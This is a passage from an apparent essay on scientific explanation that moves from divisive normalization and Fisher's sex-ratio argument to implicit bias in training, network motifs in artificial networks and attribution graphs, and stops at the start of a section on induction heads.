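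Wajnerman Paz takes a middle position, accepting that efficient coding explains something but denying that it explains why normalization is widespread. The six proposed benefits are different demands, so the systems, which lack a common circuit, may also lack a common demand. For any single system, however, both efficient-coding and mechanistic explanations are available. The efficient-coding explanation needs a mechanistic part to show that the neurons actually use the optimal strategy. Wajnerman Paz regards the normalization equation itself as an abstract model of a mechanism, one that includes only the factors that make a difference to cross-orientation suppression. His *A mechanistic perspective on canonical neural computation* (2017) defends this reading of canonical computations more generally.

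Several of the six benefits may come from solving one problem, which weakens the argument based on them. When all the inputs to a population become stronger or weaker together, that shared change uses up the neurons' limited range, makes their responses redundant and makes stimuli harder to classify. Removing it helps with all three, as the fly simulations show for redundancy and classification. Letting the strongest input dominate seems to be a separate benefit. Chirimuuta's explanation may therefore hold for a large group of sensory systems but not for every system to which researchers have applied the equation.

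Whether the equation describes a mechanism also depends on the system. In the fly, blocking GABA receptors removes the effect that one term represents, and the other terms also correspond to identifiable processes, so the equation explains a good deal by Kaplan's criterion. In V1, the equation predicts the responses, but neuroscientists still disagree about what produces the denominator. Showing that V1 neurons follow the equation is therefore less of a mechanistic explanation than Wajnerman Paz suggests.

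### One functional kind or a flexible formula

All sides of this debate assume that normalization is a functional kind, a class defined by what its members do rather than what they are made of. But "normalization" could also name a formula with enough adjustable parts to fit many unrelated curves. Published versions give each member of the pool its own weight, add a baseline, average the pool over time, or use different exponents in the numerator and denominator. The equation at the start of this section applies the exponent to each drive before summing, while the fly model applies it to a term proportional to the summed activity. If all the weights for other neurons are zero, no pool is left, and the formula describes an ordinary saturating neuron.

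Some measurements cannot distinguish these possibilities. Zayyad and colleagues define normalization as a departure from the linear sum of the responses to each stimulus, and Song and colleagues' index measures the same thing. Consider a neuron that has no pool but saturates according to 100D²/(100 + D²). Two stimuli that each supply a drive of 20 produce responses of 80 each when shown separately and 94 when shown together, so the index is 160/94, or 1.7. Most of Song and colleagues' neurons fall in a range that includes this value, yet this neuron divides only by a function of its own drive. A stricter test is whether a stimulus that does not excite the neuron still reduces its response, as happens in both the fly's neurons and V1 neurons.

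Normalization also competes with simpler rules for combining stimuli. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* describes monkey studies in which a weighted average accounted for the responses to several stimuli, and another in which the strongest stimulus often determined the response. The normalization equation can produce both results. With an exponent of 2 and high contrasts, two equally strong stimuli contribute 50 percent each. If one has twice the contrast of the other, the split is 80 to 20, and at four times the contrast it is 94 to 6. Whether the equation unifies the two rules or only redescribes them depends on whether one set of parameters can predict how the same neurons move from averaging to domination.

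A single area may also contain several kinds of normalization. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports that V1 microcircuits differ clearly in the spatial scale, tuning and timing of normalization. Two of the area's output layers differ in timing even though both have normalization pools that favour particular features. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* treats normalization as a description of what neurons compute, which many mechanisms can implement. Differences in timing are compatible with this view, but they matter if the function depends on how fast a neuron responds.

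The evidence supports a narrower category of divisive normalization than the full range of published fits. In this category, the circuit divides a neuron's drive by the activity of a pool that includes inputs which do not excite the neuron. When the pool is active, the neuron must require more drive to reach a given response, while its maximum response stays about the same, as in the fly. To test whether the category extends further, researchers could fit the parameters to some stimuli and compare their predictions for other stimuli with those of simpler rules. They could silence the pool without changing the neuron's own input and see whether suppression disappears. They could also change how inputs vary together, since the efficient-coding explanation predicts that the pool's weights will shrink if strong inputs no longer coincide.

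The claim that normalization recurs across the brain also lacks the kind of baseline that motif studies use. Lists of areas where the equation fits leave out how many areas researchers have tested without success and how often such a flexible formula would fit by chance.

### Normalization in artificial networks

Many artificial networks contain an operation much like this one. Standard transformers use layer normalization, which takes the vector at one token position, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number and may add another. A common variant skips the mean and divides by the root mean square:

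y_j = g_j x_j / √(e + (1/d) Σ x_k²)

Here d is the number of entries, e is a small constant and g_j is the learned multiplier. Squaring both sides gives the normalization equation with n = 2, except that each entry has its own g_j² and the pool is an average instead of a sum. If e is negligible, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) give the same output. Similarly, the responses of the two neurons in the earlier example barely changed when both drives doubled.

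Nearly all transformers include this operation, but only because their designers put it there, mainly to keep training stable. Gradient descent adjusts the multipliers but cannot remove the division. The operation's prevalence is therefore no evidence that learning tends to discover normalization, or that normalization is the best solution to these models' tasks.

Learned pool weights come closer to such evidence. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* (2021), Burg and colleagues trained a model to predict how neurons in macaque V1 respond to natural images. The model has one layer of filters followed by division, and training determined how strongly each orientation contributes to each pool. It predicted responses more accurately than models that apply a filter and then a simple nonlinearity without normalization, though less accurately than deep networks. Features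 were normalized mainly by others of similar orientation, contrary to the textbook view that stimuli of all orientations suppress a neuron about equally within the region that excites it. Schwartz and Simoncelli had found a similar orientation preference in suppression by stimuli surrounding that region, using weights learned from images alone.

In both studies, however, the researchers built in the division, and only the weights were learned. Burg and colleagues also trained their model to imitate neurons, so its weights describe V1 rather than what a network would learn if it were trained to see. Testing whether networks learn normalization on their own would require training networks with no built-in division, from many random starts, on inputs whose strengths vary together. If their units came to suppress one another as the equation predicts, and did so less when the inputs varied independently,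 that would show that the task and the data lead networks to learn normalization.

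## Explaining a trait by its optimum and leaving out its history

Efficient coding explains normalization by what sensory neurons have to transmit, and leaves out how evolution or experience produced it. Biologists have long explained traits in this way. Their standard example is the ratio of males to females, which is close to 1:1 in many species, even ones in which a few males could father all the young. R. A. Fisher published his explanation of this ratio in 1930. The philosopher Elliott Sober used it in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) to argue that one can explain an event without saying what caused it.

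### Fisher's argument

Suppose a generation has 20 males and 80 females, who have 160 offspring between them. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average 160/20 = 8 offspring each and the females 160/80 = 2. A son therefore gives his parents four times as many grandchildren as a daughter does. A parent with two sons and eight daughters, the typical mix, can expect 2 × 8 + 8 × 2 = 32 grandchildren. A parent with five of each can expect 50, and one with ten sons can expect 80. If offspring inherit the tendency to have sons, that tendency spreads and the share of males rises.

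In general, if M males and F females have G offspring, a parent who has a son in place of a daughter gains

G/M − G/F

grandchildren. This is 6 in the example. At 40 males and 60 females it has fallen to 1.3, and at 50 of each it is zero. If the population had started with 80 males and 20 females, the gain would have been −6, and the tendency to have daughters would have spread instead. The starting ratio affects the direction of the change and how long it takes, but not where it ends. It drops out of the explanation because the sign of the gain depends only on which sex is rarer.

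The argument depends on several assumptions. One is that sons and daughters cost the same to raise. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, gives a more general formula from the biologist Eric Charnov. If a son costs C₁ and a daughter C₂, a parent can exchange one daughter for C₂/C₁ sons. The exchange stops paying when C₁M = C₂F, so the share of males settles at

r = C₂ / (C₁ + C₂).

At equilibrium, parents as a whole invest the same amount in sons as in daughters. The numbers of sons and daughters are therefore equal only when each takes the same investment to raise. If a son takes twice as much as a daughter, one third of the offspring will be male.

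Parents must also differ in their tendency to have sons, and their offspring must inherit the difference, or the advantage of the rarer sex won't change the sex ratio. This is doubtful in mammals. Half of a father's sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y, which produces roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters anyway, so Fisher's argument may explain only why this mechanism has lasted. Finally, mating must be random. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that if brothers compete to mate with their own sisters, a mother gains little from extra sons, and the equilibrium shifts towards daughters.

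### An equilibrium need not be an optimum

The 1:1 ratio is stable, but it isn't the best ratio for the population. If each female bears two young and a few males are enough to fertilize them all, a population of 100 produces 160 offspring with 80 females but only 100 with 50. The 1:1 ratio isn't the best strategy for a parent either, because once the sexes are equally common, ten sons yield as many grandchildren as ten daughters. Fisher's argument shows that the population is stable at this ratio, but not that the ratio maximizes anything.

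A population also can't always reach an optimum. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do better than people with none or two. But on average, only half the children of two parents with one copy each will have one copy themselves, so a population can't consist entirely of the fittest type. Selection leads to a stable mixture instead.

Proving that a trait is the best one available is therefore not enough to explain why a population has it. Rice divides an optimality explanation into two parts. The first is the optimality model, which has a set of possible strategies, a quantity to maximize or minimize, and a function that relates the strategies to that quantity and includes the relevant constraints and trade-offs. The second is a set of assumptions about why the system should end up at the optimum.

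Rice's example is a study of dung flies by Geoffrey Parker (1978). Females mate with several males, and the last to mate fertilizes about 80 percent of the eggs. The longer a male copulates, the more eggs he fertilizes, but with diminishing returns, and he loses time he could spend finding the next female. Parker found that searching for a female and guarding her afterwards took 156 minutes on average. If p(c) is the share of eggs fertilized in c minutes of copulation, the best c maximizes the rate

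p(c) / (156 + c).

Given the curve Parker measured, a male's fertilization rate is highest when copulation lasts 41 minutes. The flies averaged 36. To explain why flies copulate for about that long, one must add that males with a higher fertilization rate leave more descendants, that sons inherit their fathers' behaviour, and that chance doesn't outweigh selection.

The strength of the explanation also depends on how much worse the alternatives are. Suppose that p(c) is proportional to 1 − e^(−kc), with k = 0.0635 per minute, which puts the optimum at 41 minutes. A male that stops after 36 minutes then achieves 99.5 percent of the best rate, and one that stays for an hour achieves 96 percent. Selection between 36 and 41 minutes would be weak, so the model explains the exact average much less well than it explains why the flies don't stop after five minutes.

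### Whether these explanations are causal

Many philosophers agree with David Lewis that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Sober regarded Fisher's argument as a counterexample because it covers a range of possible histories without identifying the actual one. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* quotes the central step: "disjunctions of causal scenarios will sometimes fail to say what the cause is."

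Sober distinguished global equilibria, which a system reaches from every starting point, from local ones, which it reaches only from some. The more local the equilibrium, the more an explanation must include about where the system began. If two traits each do better when rare, any mixture of them leads to the same equilibrium, and the only starting points to exclude are populations in which one trait is missing. If each trait instead does better when common, the mixed equilibrium is unstable. Whichever trait starts above the threshold takes over, so an explanation of the result must include the starting mixture.

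Michael Strevens replies that an equilibrium explanation does contain causal information. When a ball comes to rest at the bottom of a basin, the explanation includes the facts that it started somewhere on the rim and took one of the paths down from there. Rice objects that if the explanation worked because of this small amount of information, adding the ball's actual path would improve it. For a general pattern, such as the 1:1 ratio across many species, adding the actual path would make the explanation worse, since each species has its own. But Strevens, as Potochnik points out in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, wants explanations to omit whatever makes no difference to the outcome. Pendergraft likewise gives up the principle that more causal information always makes an explanation better, but still holds that every explanation must contain some.

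Rice goes further than Sober and argues that the relationships in an optimality model aren't causal at all. Parker's model contains no sequence of events, only a curve and a line tangent to it. Its central trade-off is that time spent on one activity isn't available for another, and Rice doubts that anyone could intervene on that. Optimality models also include, and often need, assumptions that are false of every real population, such as infinite size.

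The best answer is that an experimenter could intervene on some of the conditions that determine the optimum. Nobody can make time unlimited, but crowding the females together would let males find them sooner. If searching and guarding took 78 minutes, the illustrative curve would put the best copulation time at about 33 minutes. Similarly, Fisher's equilibrium would move if sons took more parental resources to raise. On James Woodward's account, a relationship is causal if we can use it to predict how an outcome would change under an intervention, and Potochnik reports that Woodward and Jaakko Kuorikoski classify equilibrium explanations as causal for this reason.

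Potochnik also argues that such explanations can be better than detailed ones, and gives a reason. A cup of coffee is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit because it has stood for hours in a room at that temperature. This explanation identifies what the coffee's temperature depends on and the range of cases in which the dependence holds, since cold tea would have reached the same temperature. A description of how this particular cup lost its heat might not reveal that range. The requirement to state the range is useful whether or not the explanation is called causal. Potochnik does call it causal, but one could object that this stretches the word to cover explanations that trace no actual process, and that the disagreement with Sober is then mostly about the label.

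Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, propose a different source of explanatory power. Their main example is a model of fluids in which particles hop in six possible directions on a hexagonal grid. Real fluids don't move this way, but the averaged motion of thousands of such particles closely resembles real flow. On their view, the model explains the flow because physicists can show why the differences between the grid and a real fluid don't matter. Physicists do this by repeatedly replacing groups of neighbouring elements with an average, which removes detail, and identifying all the systems that end up in the same final state. Batterman and Rice extend the idea to Fisher's sex-ratio model and to populations with a 1:1 ratio.

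Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that belonging to the same class is itself a feature the model and the fluid share, so the account becomes the kind that Batterman and Rice reject. If shared membership were enough for an explanation, the fluid would also explain the model. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that what needs explaining is why such different systems behave alike, not how any one of them behaves. That answers the point about asymmetry, but not the criticism by Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, that averaging shows that the details are irrelevant without showing why. Averaging also can't explain why sons and daughters take equal resources to raise in sheep but not in bees. Povich notes that Batterman and Rice do not say what mathematical method would replace averaging in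 biology.

Such a method exists for one case in neuroscience. Class I neurons begin firing slowly when they receive a weak current and fire steadily faster as it increases. They occur in rats and crustaceans, among other animals, and differ in their molecular makeup. Mathematicians can reduce detailed models of many such neurons to a single simple model. David Kaplan's criterion would require the variables in this model to correspond to parts of a particular neuron. They do not, but Ross argues in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* that the model still explains the shared behaviour. The reduction shows mathematically that the details are irrelevant to this behaviour, which would otherwise be an assumption that someone has to test.

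### The charge of assuming adaptation

In a 1979 article, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused many biologists of assuming that traits are adaptations. They argued that these biologists divide an organism into separate traits and propose a purpose for each. If a trait falls short of the ideal, they blame a trade-off with some other trait, and if the proposed purpose proves wrong, they suggest another, so no observation can count against adaptation. Gould and Lewontin's example was the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*. Even if the animal used them for something, that wouldn't explain their size, which could be a by-product of the growth of the head and hind legs. The biological term "spandrel", for a trait that arose as a by-product, comes from the same article.

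John Maynard Smith had set out the standard defence a year earlier, and he and Parker restated it in 1990. Biologists who test an optimality model take it for granted that organisms are optimal, and test their assumptions about which strategies are possible, what selection maximizes and what constrains it. On this view, the gap between 41 and 36 minutes is a reason to look for a drawback of mating that Parker left out, not to conclude that flies copulate for the wrong length of time.

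If optimality is an assumption, as in this defence, a successful model is poor evidence for it, and anyone can repair a failed model by changing its other assumptions, as happened with the *Pseudomonas* loop. The defence is stronger when the constraints are measured separately. Parker measured the fertilization curve and the 156 minutes before calculating the optimum, so he could not adjust them to match the flies. Steven Orzack and Sober have proposed using optimality models to test adaptationism, but according to Rice's *Optimality Explanations* (2012), few if any evolutionary biologists do so.

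### Evolved circuits and trained ones

Natural selection and gradient descent both adjust a circuit according to how well it performs. In *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (2025), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank asks how similar the resulting circuits are and answers, "Mostly, we do not know." No theory yet predicts which differences between the two kinds of circuit are unavoidable, so he compares examples.

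The first is a network whose internal wiring is random and never changes. It has 20 nodes that feed back on one another, and their values follow

x(t + Δt) = (1 − α) x(t) + α tanh[W x(t) + V u(t + Δt)],

where x is the list of node values, u is the input, W and V are fixed random weights, α sets how fast the nodes change, and tanh keeps their values within bounds. The input was a sum of three sine waves. Frank fitted only a regression that used the node values to predict the input two time units later. On a later stretch of the input, the predictions were good with just 7 of the 20 nodes. When Frank removed the penalty on large regression weights, the regression used all 20 and fitted almost perfectly.

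The feedback lets the network retain traces of earlier inputs, and many random wirings provide such feedback. The demands of prediction therefore explain the fitted regression and the need for some kind of memory, but not why node 3 connects to node 11. Frank suggests that evolved circuits may often have similarly arbitrary wiring, because once a random network works well enough, selection may be too weak to refine it. Selection should prune circuits more finely in bacteria than in animals, because bacteria have limited room for proteins and large populations, in which selection outweighs chance more easily. If so, optimality will explain more of the wiring in *E. coli* than in a human cell.

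### What training optimizes

Researchers who study trained networks have a large advantage over biologists, who have to infer fitness, often from a stand-in such as the number of eggs fertilized. The loss is an explicit formula that researchers can evaluate at every training step, and they can also repeat the training from new starting weights. But knowing the loss isn't enough to predict which network training will produce.

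A network with two weights shows this. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (2, 1) with the right answer 5. The loss is (2w₁ + w₂ − 5)², so every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 gives zero loss. Gradient descent changes w₁ by twice as much as w₂ at each step, because the slope of the loss is twice as steep for w₁, so w₁ − 2w₂ stays constant during training. Training from (0, 0), where this quantity is 0, ends at (2, 1), and training from (3, −6), where it is 15, ends at (5, −5).

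The result also depends on the training method. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, scales each weight's steps by the size of its recent slopes, which in this example makes both weights change by the same amount.

| Starting weights | Training method | Final weights | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2 |
| (3, −6) | Gradient descent | (5, −5) | 5 |
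| (0, 0) | Adam | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |

All three networks have zero loss, but they give different answers to a new input. Each method has an implicit bias toward certain zero-loss solutions. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent reaches the solution at the shortest straight-line distance, while Adam reaches the one that minimizes the largest change to any weight. Training therefore optimizes the loss together with criteria like these, which researchers can state exactly only for fairly simple networks.

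An explicit preference among solutions can remove the influence of the starting weights. Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights, here 0.01(w₁² + w₂²), which leaves a single best solution very close to (2, 1). Gradient descent reaches it from any start, but slowly. With a step size of 0.05, the error on the training example halves at every step and is negligible after 20. The quantity w₁ − 2w₂ shrinks by a thousandth per step, so it needs about 700 steps to halve. If training from (3, −6) stops after 20 steps, the network has learned the task, but its weights are still near (4.9, −4.9) and depend mostly on where it started.

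Larger networks can have the same loss for several reasons, some of which don't matter for explaining a circuit. In the network that computes the gap between two numbers, multiplying a unit's input weights by ten and dividing its output weight by ten changes nothing of interest. The versions with two and four working units are different circuits that compute the same function. Other networks, like those in the table, agree on the training examples but not elsewhere, so they compute different functions.

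Gould and Lewontin's complaint also applies to implicit preferences. If a circuit does not achieve the lowest loss, someone can always suggest that the training method must favor it for some other reason. That suggestion explains something only if the preference follows from the method itself or has correctly predicted the outcome of other training runs.

### When the history can be left out

In the example with two weights and no weight decay, the training data explain why 2w₁ + w₂ = 5, whatever the starting weights. They don't explain why w₁ = 2, which also depends on the start and the method. So the question is never whether a network's history matters as a whole, but whether it matters for a particular feature. An explanation can leave the history out if nearly all the usual starting points lead to networks with that feature, and if the task, the data, the architecture and the training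 method explain why. Showing this takes four steps:

1. State the feature and everything that training optimizes, including penalties and known preferences, without adjusting them to fit the circuit.
2. Show that the solutions that do about equally well all have the feature. If some do not, and the difference in loss is too small to affect training in the time available, the choice between them may depend on the start.
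3. Show that training reaches these solutions from the usual starting weights within the usual number of steps.
4. Change the task, the data or the penalties, and check that the feature changes as predicted, as the sex ratio should if sons become more expensive.

The two-unit gap network passes the second step but fails the third, because many seeds start with a silent unit. Passing only the third step isn't enough either, because most eight-unit networks contain silent units that the task does not require.

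If training reaches a solution only from small starting weights, the equilibrium is local, and the explanation has to include that condition. If there are two good designs and the seed determines which one training reaches, the task explains only why the network has one of the two.

The second step is easiest on small tasks where someone can derive the best solution, such as modular addition. The third is hardest for large language models, because few developers can afford to train the same model many times. Developers also usually stop training while the loss is still falling, so the final weights aren't an equilibrium. Anyone explaining a feature of such a model therefore has to show that it forms early and persists, or include how long training lasted in the explanation.

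## Counting motifs in artificial neural networks

Biologists count motifs in *E. coli* using one graph, which shows which genes regulate which others. Researchers can draw several different graphs of an artificial network, and what a frequent pattern means depends on which graph they use.

| Graph | Node | Edge | What a common pattern could tell us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | A unit | A weight too large to ignore | What training produces |
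| Architecture built from chosen motifs | A unit | A connection that the designer put there | What the pattern can do |
| Attribution graph | A token, a feature or a possible output | The influence of one node on another, on one prompt | How the model handled that prompt |

### Trained weights

In a standard multilayer perceptron, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Training doesn't change this wiring, so counting all the connections would reveal nothing about learning. Researchers therefore discard the weak connections and count patterns among the strong ones.

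Zambra, Maritan and Testolin (2020), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, counted patterns of four and five nodes in small networks before and after training them to sort artificial data into four classes. Their main network had 31 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and four outputs. The features formed a branching hierarchy in one data set and four separate groups in the other. They also compared three ways of choosing the random starting weights.

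After training, the Z-scores for four-node patterns were similar across all three starting schemes. Several of the common patterns, including the diamond, are also common in cell signalling networks. Zambra and colleagues suggest that such motifs may form because they process information efficiently.

However, in two of the three schemes much the same profile was present before training. One of these, Xavier, draws every weight independently. A network with such weights has no structure beyond its layers and the number of strong weights between them, so a null model that kept both would give Z-scores near zero. The early profile therefore probably reflects the layered design, a possibility that Zambra and colleagues acknowledge. Learning had a clearer effect in the third scheme, which started with smaller weights and a flatter profile. Its strong weights grew by an average of 23 to 37 percent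 in size, against 4 to 9 percent in the other two. Five-node patterns differed between the data sets, but the researchers could not tell whether the data, the starting weights or noise in training caused the difference.

*Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks* (2025) used larger networks and many more seeds. Zahn, Daniel and Kutz trained 350 networks to control a simulated hovering moth. Given the moth's state at the start and end of a movement, each network had to output the forces that produced it. They then repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the networks until 98 percent of the weights were gone. They compared each pruned network with 1,000 random ones that had the same number of units and connections in each layer.

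The 350 networks ended up with similar profiles. Chains (X → Y → Z) were much rarer than in the random networks. Converging pairs (two units that connect to the same third unit), diverging pairs, bi-fans and bi-parallels were much more common. At 98 percent sparsity, the average Z-scores were mostly above 10 or below −10.

Most of these Z-scores give little information about wiring patterns, because the null model did not fix each unit's degrees. A unit with k incoming edges is the target of k(k − 1)/2 converging pairs. If ten units have four incoming edges each, there are 60 pairs. If five of the units have eight each and the others have none, there are 140 pairs from the same number of edges. The high score for converging pairs therefore means only that some units kept many more inputs than others. The number of chains through a unit is its incoming edges times its outgoing ones, so the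 low score for chains means that units with many inputs tended to have few outputs. *People, Places & Things* (2026) makes the general point, for networks of research projects, that a null model that keeps every degree reproduces such counts exactly. Bi-fans and bi-parallels do not depend on degrees alone, but unequal degrees make them more common too.

The agreement among the 350 seeds still suggests that training and pruning reliably produce the same kind of inequality among units, whatever the starting weights. It does not link that inequality to flight control, because every network learned the same task and went through the same pruning. Zahn and colleagues propose comparing these networks with randomly pruned ones. Comparing them with networks trained on a different task would be equally useful.

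### Networks built from chosen motifs

Neither of these studies could have found a feed-forward loop, because the loop's direct edge has to skip a layer and every edge in these networks runs to the next layer. Researchers who want to study the loop in such networks have to build it in.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks*, analysed 882,000 three-node motifs of this kind. In each loop, two units feed an output unit, and one of the two also feeds the other. As in gene networks, the two paths agree in a coherent loop and oppose each other in an incoherent one. The control was a "collider", which lacks the edge between the two input units. Zhang, in *A 1,805-day exploration revealing how network structure shapes artificial neural networks*, writes that the project began with networks whose wiring had evolved. Some learned faster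 and tolerated noise better than others, and these differences seemed related to the wiring. But the team could not control which motifs evolved, so they turned to isolated motifs and later to larger networks with fixed wiring.

The incoherent loops could represent a wider range of functions and were numerically more stable. In 97,240 training runs with fixed wiring, networks of coherent loops first learned the regions where the output changes most steeply, while networks of incoherent loops did not. The incoherent networks were also more robust to noise, during and after training, in tasks ranging from reinforcement learning to medical applications.

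A small example suggests why the signs might matter. Suppose Z receives X directly, with a weight of 1, and Y passes on only the part of X above 1. If Y's weight onto Z is −2, the loop is incoherent, and as X rises from 0 to 2, Z rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. If Y's weight is +2, the loop is coherent and Z rises to 4. As long as each unit responds more strongly to a larger input, a coherent loop cannot produce a rise followed by a fall. It can also amplify noise more. When X is above 1, an error of 0.1 in X changes Z by 0.3 in the coherent loop but only by 0.1 in the incoherent one. Training could reduce this sensitivity by shrinking the coherent loop's weights, so the incoherent loop will not always be less sensitive to noise.

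Other researchers have built motifs into recurrent networks, in which units feed back on one another. *Functional building blocks of neural networks*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), sorts the 13 connected three-node patterns into three levels according to the dynamics they produce. Networks became either more robust or more flexible depending on the mixture of patterns built into them.

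Changing the mixture of motifs in a network also changes simpler properties, such as the number of connections, because the 13 patterns have between two and six edges. Krauss, Zankl and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of structure and dynamics in three-neuron motifs*, exhaustively compared networks of three on-off neurons whose connections could be excitatory, inhibitory or absent. A network's behavior correlated only weakly with its detailed wiring but depended strongly on the balance between excitation and inhibition. Tests of a motif's effect should therefore hold both this balance and the number of connections constant. Comparing coherent with incoherent loops makes this easier, because both kinds have three edges and, if all eight types are equally common, the same average number of negative edges.

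Another approach is to start with many different networks and test which features predict performance. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) counted all three-node patterns in small recurrent networks, then trained a separate network to predict their performance from structural features, including these counts, the number of connections and the number of cycles. Motif counts would belong in the explanation if adding them to the simpler features improved predictions for new networks.

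Building a motif into a network shows what the motif can do, but not that training would produce it. The results on incoherent loops suggest a way to check. Researchers could fix a wiring that contains many loops, give the edges random signs and let training change the signs. About half of the loops would be incoherent at the start, since four of the eight types are incoherent. If training on noisy data reliably raised that share, and training on clean data raised it less, gradient descent would be producing the design that Zhang and colleagues found to be more robust.

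### Feed-forward loops in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features inside a language model influenced one another and the output on one prompt. To build one, *Circuit Tracing* uses a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components replace the model's MLPs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the graph's nodes as the tokens of the prompt, the features active at particular layers and token positions, and the candidates for the next token. Each directed edge has a weight that measures how much its source node contributed to its target.

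Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They noticed that one node often influences another along several paths of different lengths, and compared this to the coherent feed-forward loop in Alon's work. For example, when the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas promote the answer "Austin" both directly and through features for Texas.

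The resemblance is in the wiring, not in the loop's best-tested function, which is to delay a cell's response while protein Y builds up. A single pass through a transformer has no such delay, because each feature is computed once and both contributions are already in the residual stream when the later feature reads from it. The graph also doesn't show whether both paths are needed (an AND gate) or either is enough (an OR gate). Researchers would have to suppress one path at a time to find out.

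### Why the null model has to keep layer order

Lindsey and colleagues found these loops by inspecting individual graphs. Showing that the loops are unusually common would require comparing the graphs with randomized ones, but the direction of influence complicates this comparison. Influence in a transformer runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so any three nodes that are all linked to one another must form a feed-forward loop, in which the earliest influences the other two and the middle one influences the last.

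Suppose a graph has 100 nodes in a fixed order, every edge runs forward, and each pair of nodes is linked independently with probability 1/2. There are 161,700 ways to choose three nodes, and each trio forms a feed-forward loop if all three pairs are linked, which has probability (1/2)³, or 1/8. The expected number of feed-forward loops is therefore about 20,200, all arising by chance.

Now place the same number of edges without regard to order. There are 9,900 possible directed edges and 2,475 actual ones, so each possible edge exists with probability 1/4. A pair has exactly one edge between them with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/8. Three quarters of the triangles made of such edges are feed-forward loops, and the rest are feedback loops. The expected number of feed-forward loops is

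161,700 × (3/8)³ × 3/4 ≈ 6,400.

Both cases follow from a random model in *Motif analysis in directed ordered networks and applications to food webs* (Paulau, Feenders and Blasius, 2015) that gives upward and downward edges separate probabilities. The table adds an intermediate case in which half of the pairs are linked and each link points in a random direction.

| What the random network keeps | Feed-forward loops | Feedback loops | Two-way links |
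|---|---|---|---|
| Share of linked pairs, forward direction | 20,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of linked pairs only | 15,200 | 5,100 | 0 |
| Number of edges only | 6,400 | 2,100 | 310 |

Against the null model in the last row, the forward-only graph would have a Z-score close to 50, because the number of loops in those random networks has a standard deviation of only about 280. The excess of loops comes entirely from the direction of flow.

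Standard edge swapping keeps every node's degrees but does not solve this problem. Suppose the edges 1 → 2 and 3 → 4 both run forward. Swapping their targets gives 1 → 4 and 3 → 2, and 3 → 2 runs backward. A suitable null model would exclude that swap. *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks* (Goñi, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues, 2010) showed how much the choice of null model matters for real networks without cycles, including a citation network and a network of PhD students and their advisers. These networks looked more ordered than chance when the randomization ignored the direction of links, and close to random when it preserved direction.

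An informal 2026 census of 99 attribution graphs illustrates the error. It appeared as a forum post that the site's automated screening rejected, so its figures are not good evidence about language models. The post reports that feed-forward loops are strongly enriched and patterns with two-way links are strongly depleted, and it describes a null model that keeps edges pointing from earlier to later layers. That depletion is impossible with such a null model, because neither the real graph nor any randomized version could contain a two-way link, and the Z-score would be zero divided by zero. The randomized graphs must have contained backward edges, which may explain some or all of the reported enrichment of feed-forward loops.

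*Global network structure of dominance hierarchy of ant workers* (2014) points out that only four of the 13 connected three-node patterns can occur in a graph without cycles: the chain, the converging pair, the diverging pair and the feed-forward loop. If a census of a feed-forward network reports a Z-score for any of the other nine, its null model has not kept the network's feed-forward order.

Comparing a network with random networks that keep the order of its nodes may still not be enough. Suppose the first 50 nodes of the example belong to early layers and the last 50 to late ones, and that 75 percent of pairs within each half are linked but only 25 percent of pairs across the halves. The number of edges hardly changes, but the expected number of feed-forward loops rises to about 22,300. Forward-only random networks have a standard deviation of about 100, so this graph would have a Z-score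 above 20 only because nearby layers are more densely linked. Nearness between neurons has the same effect in the worm's wiring.

*A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper on applying network neuroscience methods to transformers, recommends null models that preserve the architecture, edge density, node degrees and layer order. Its proposed protocol also preserves the edge density between each pair of layers, which would address the last example. The paper reports no experiments, but it proposes testing whether the motif profiles of fine-tuned models group them by behaviour. It would consider the idea refuted if the profiles disappeared under properly calibrated null models.

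The closest large study to a motif count so far is *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, in which Deng and Jin linked features of the language model Gemma 3 that tend to be active together, using 16,384 features per layer and a million tokens of text. Their networks share several large-scale properties with the cortex, such as hubs and tightly connected communities. But co-activation has no direction, so these networks cannot show whether directed motifs such as feed-forward loops are common. There seems to be no sound evidence yet that language models contain more of these loops than their layered design and density of connections would produce anyway.

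## How an induction head works and what it contributes

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. Once a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found these heads by working out what the weights of very small transformers compute, not by counting motifs. Their models had one or two attention layers and no MLPs, and the two-layer models combined heads from different layers mainly to form induction heads.

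### From "A B C A" to "B"

An attention head multiplies the residual-stream vector x at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value:

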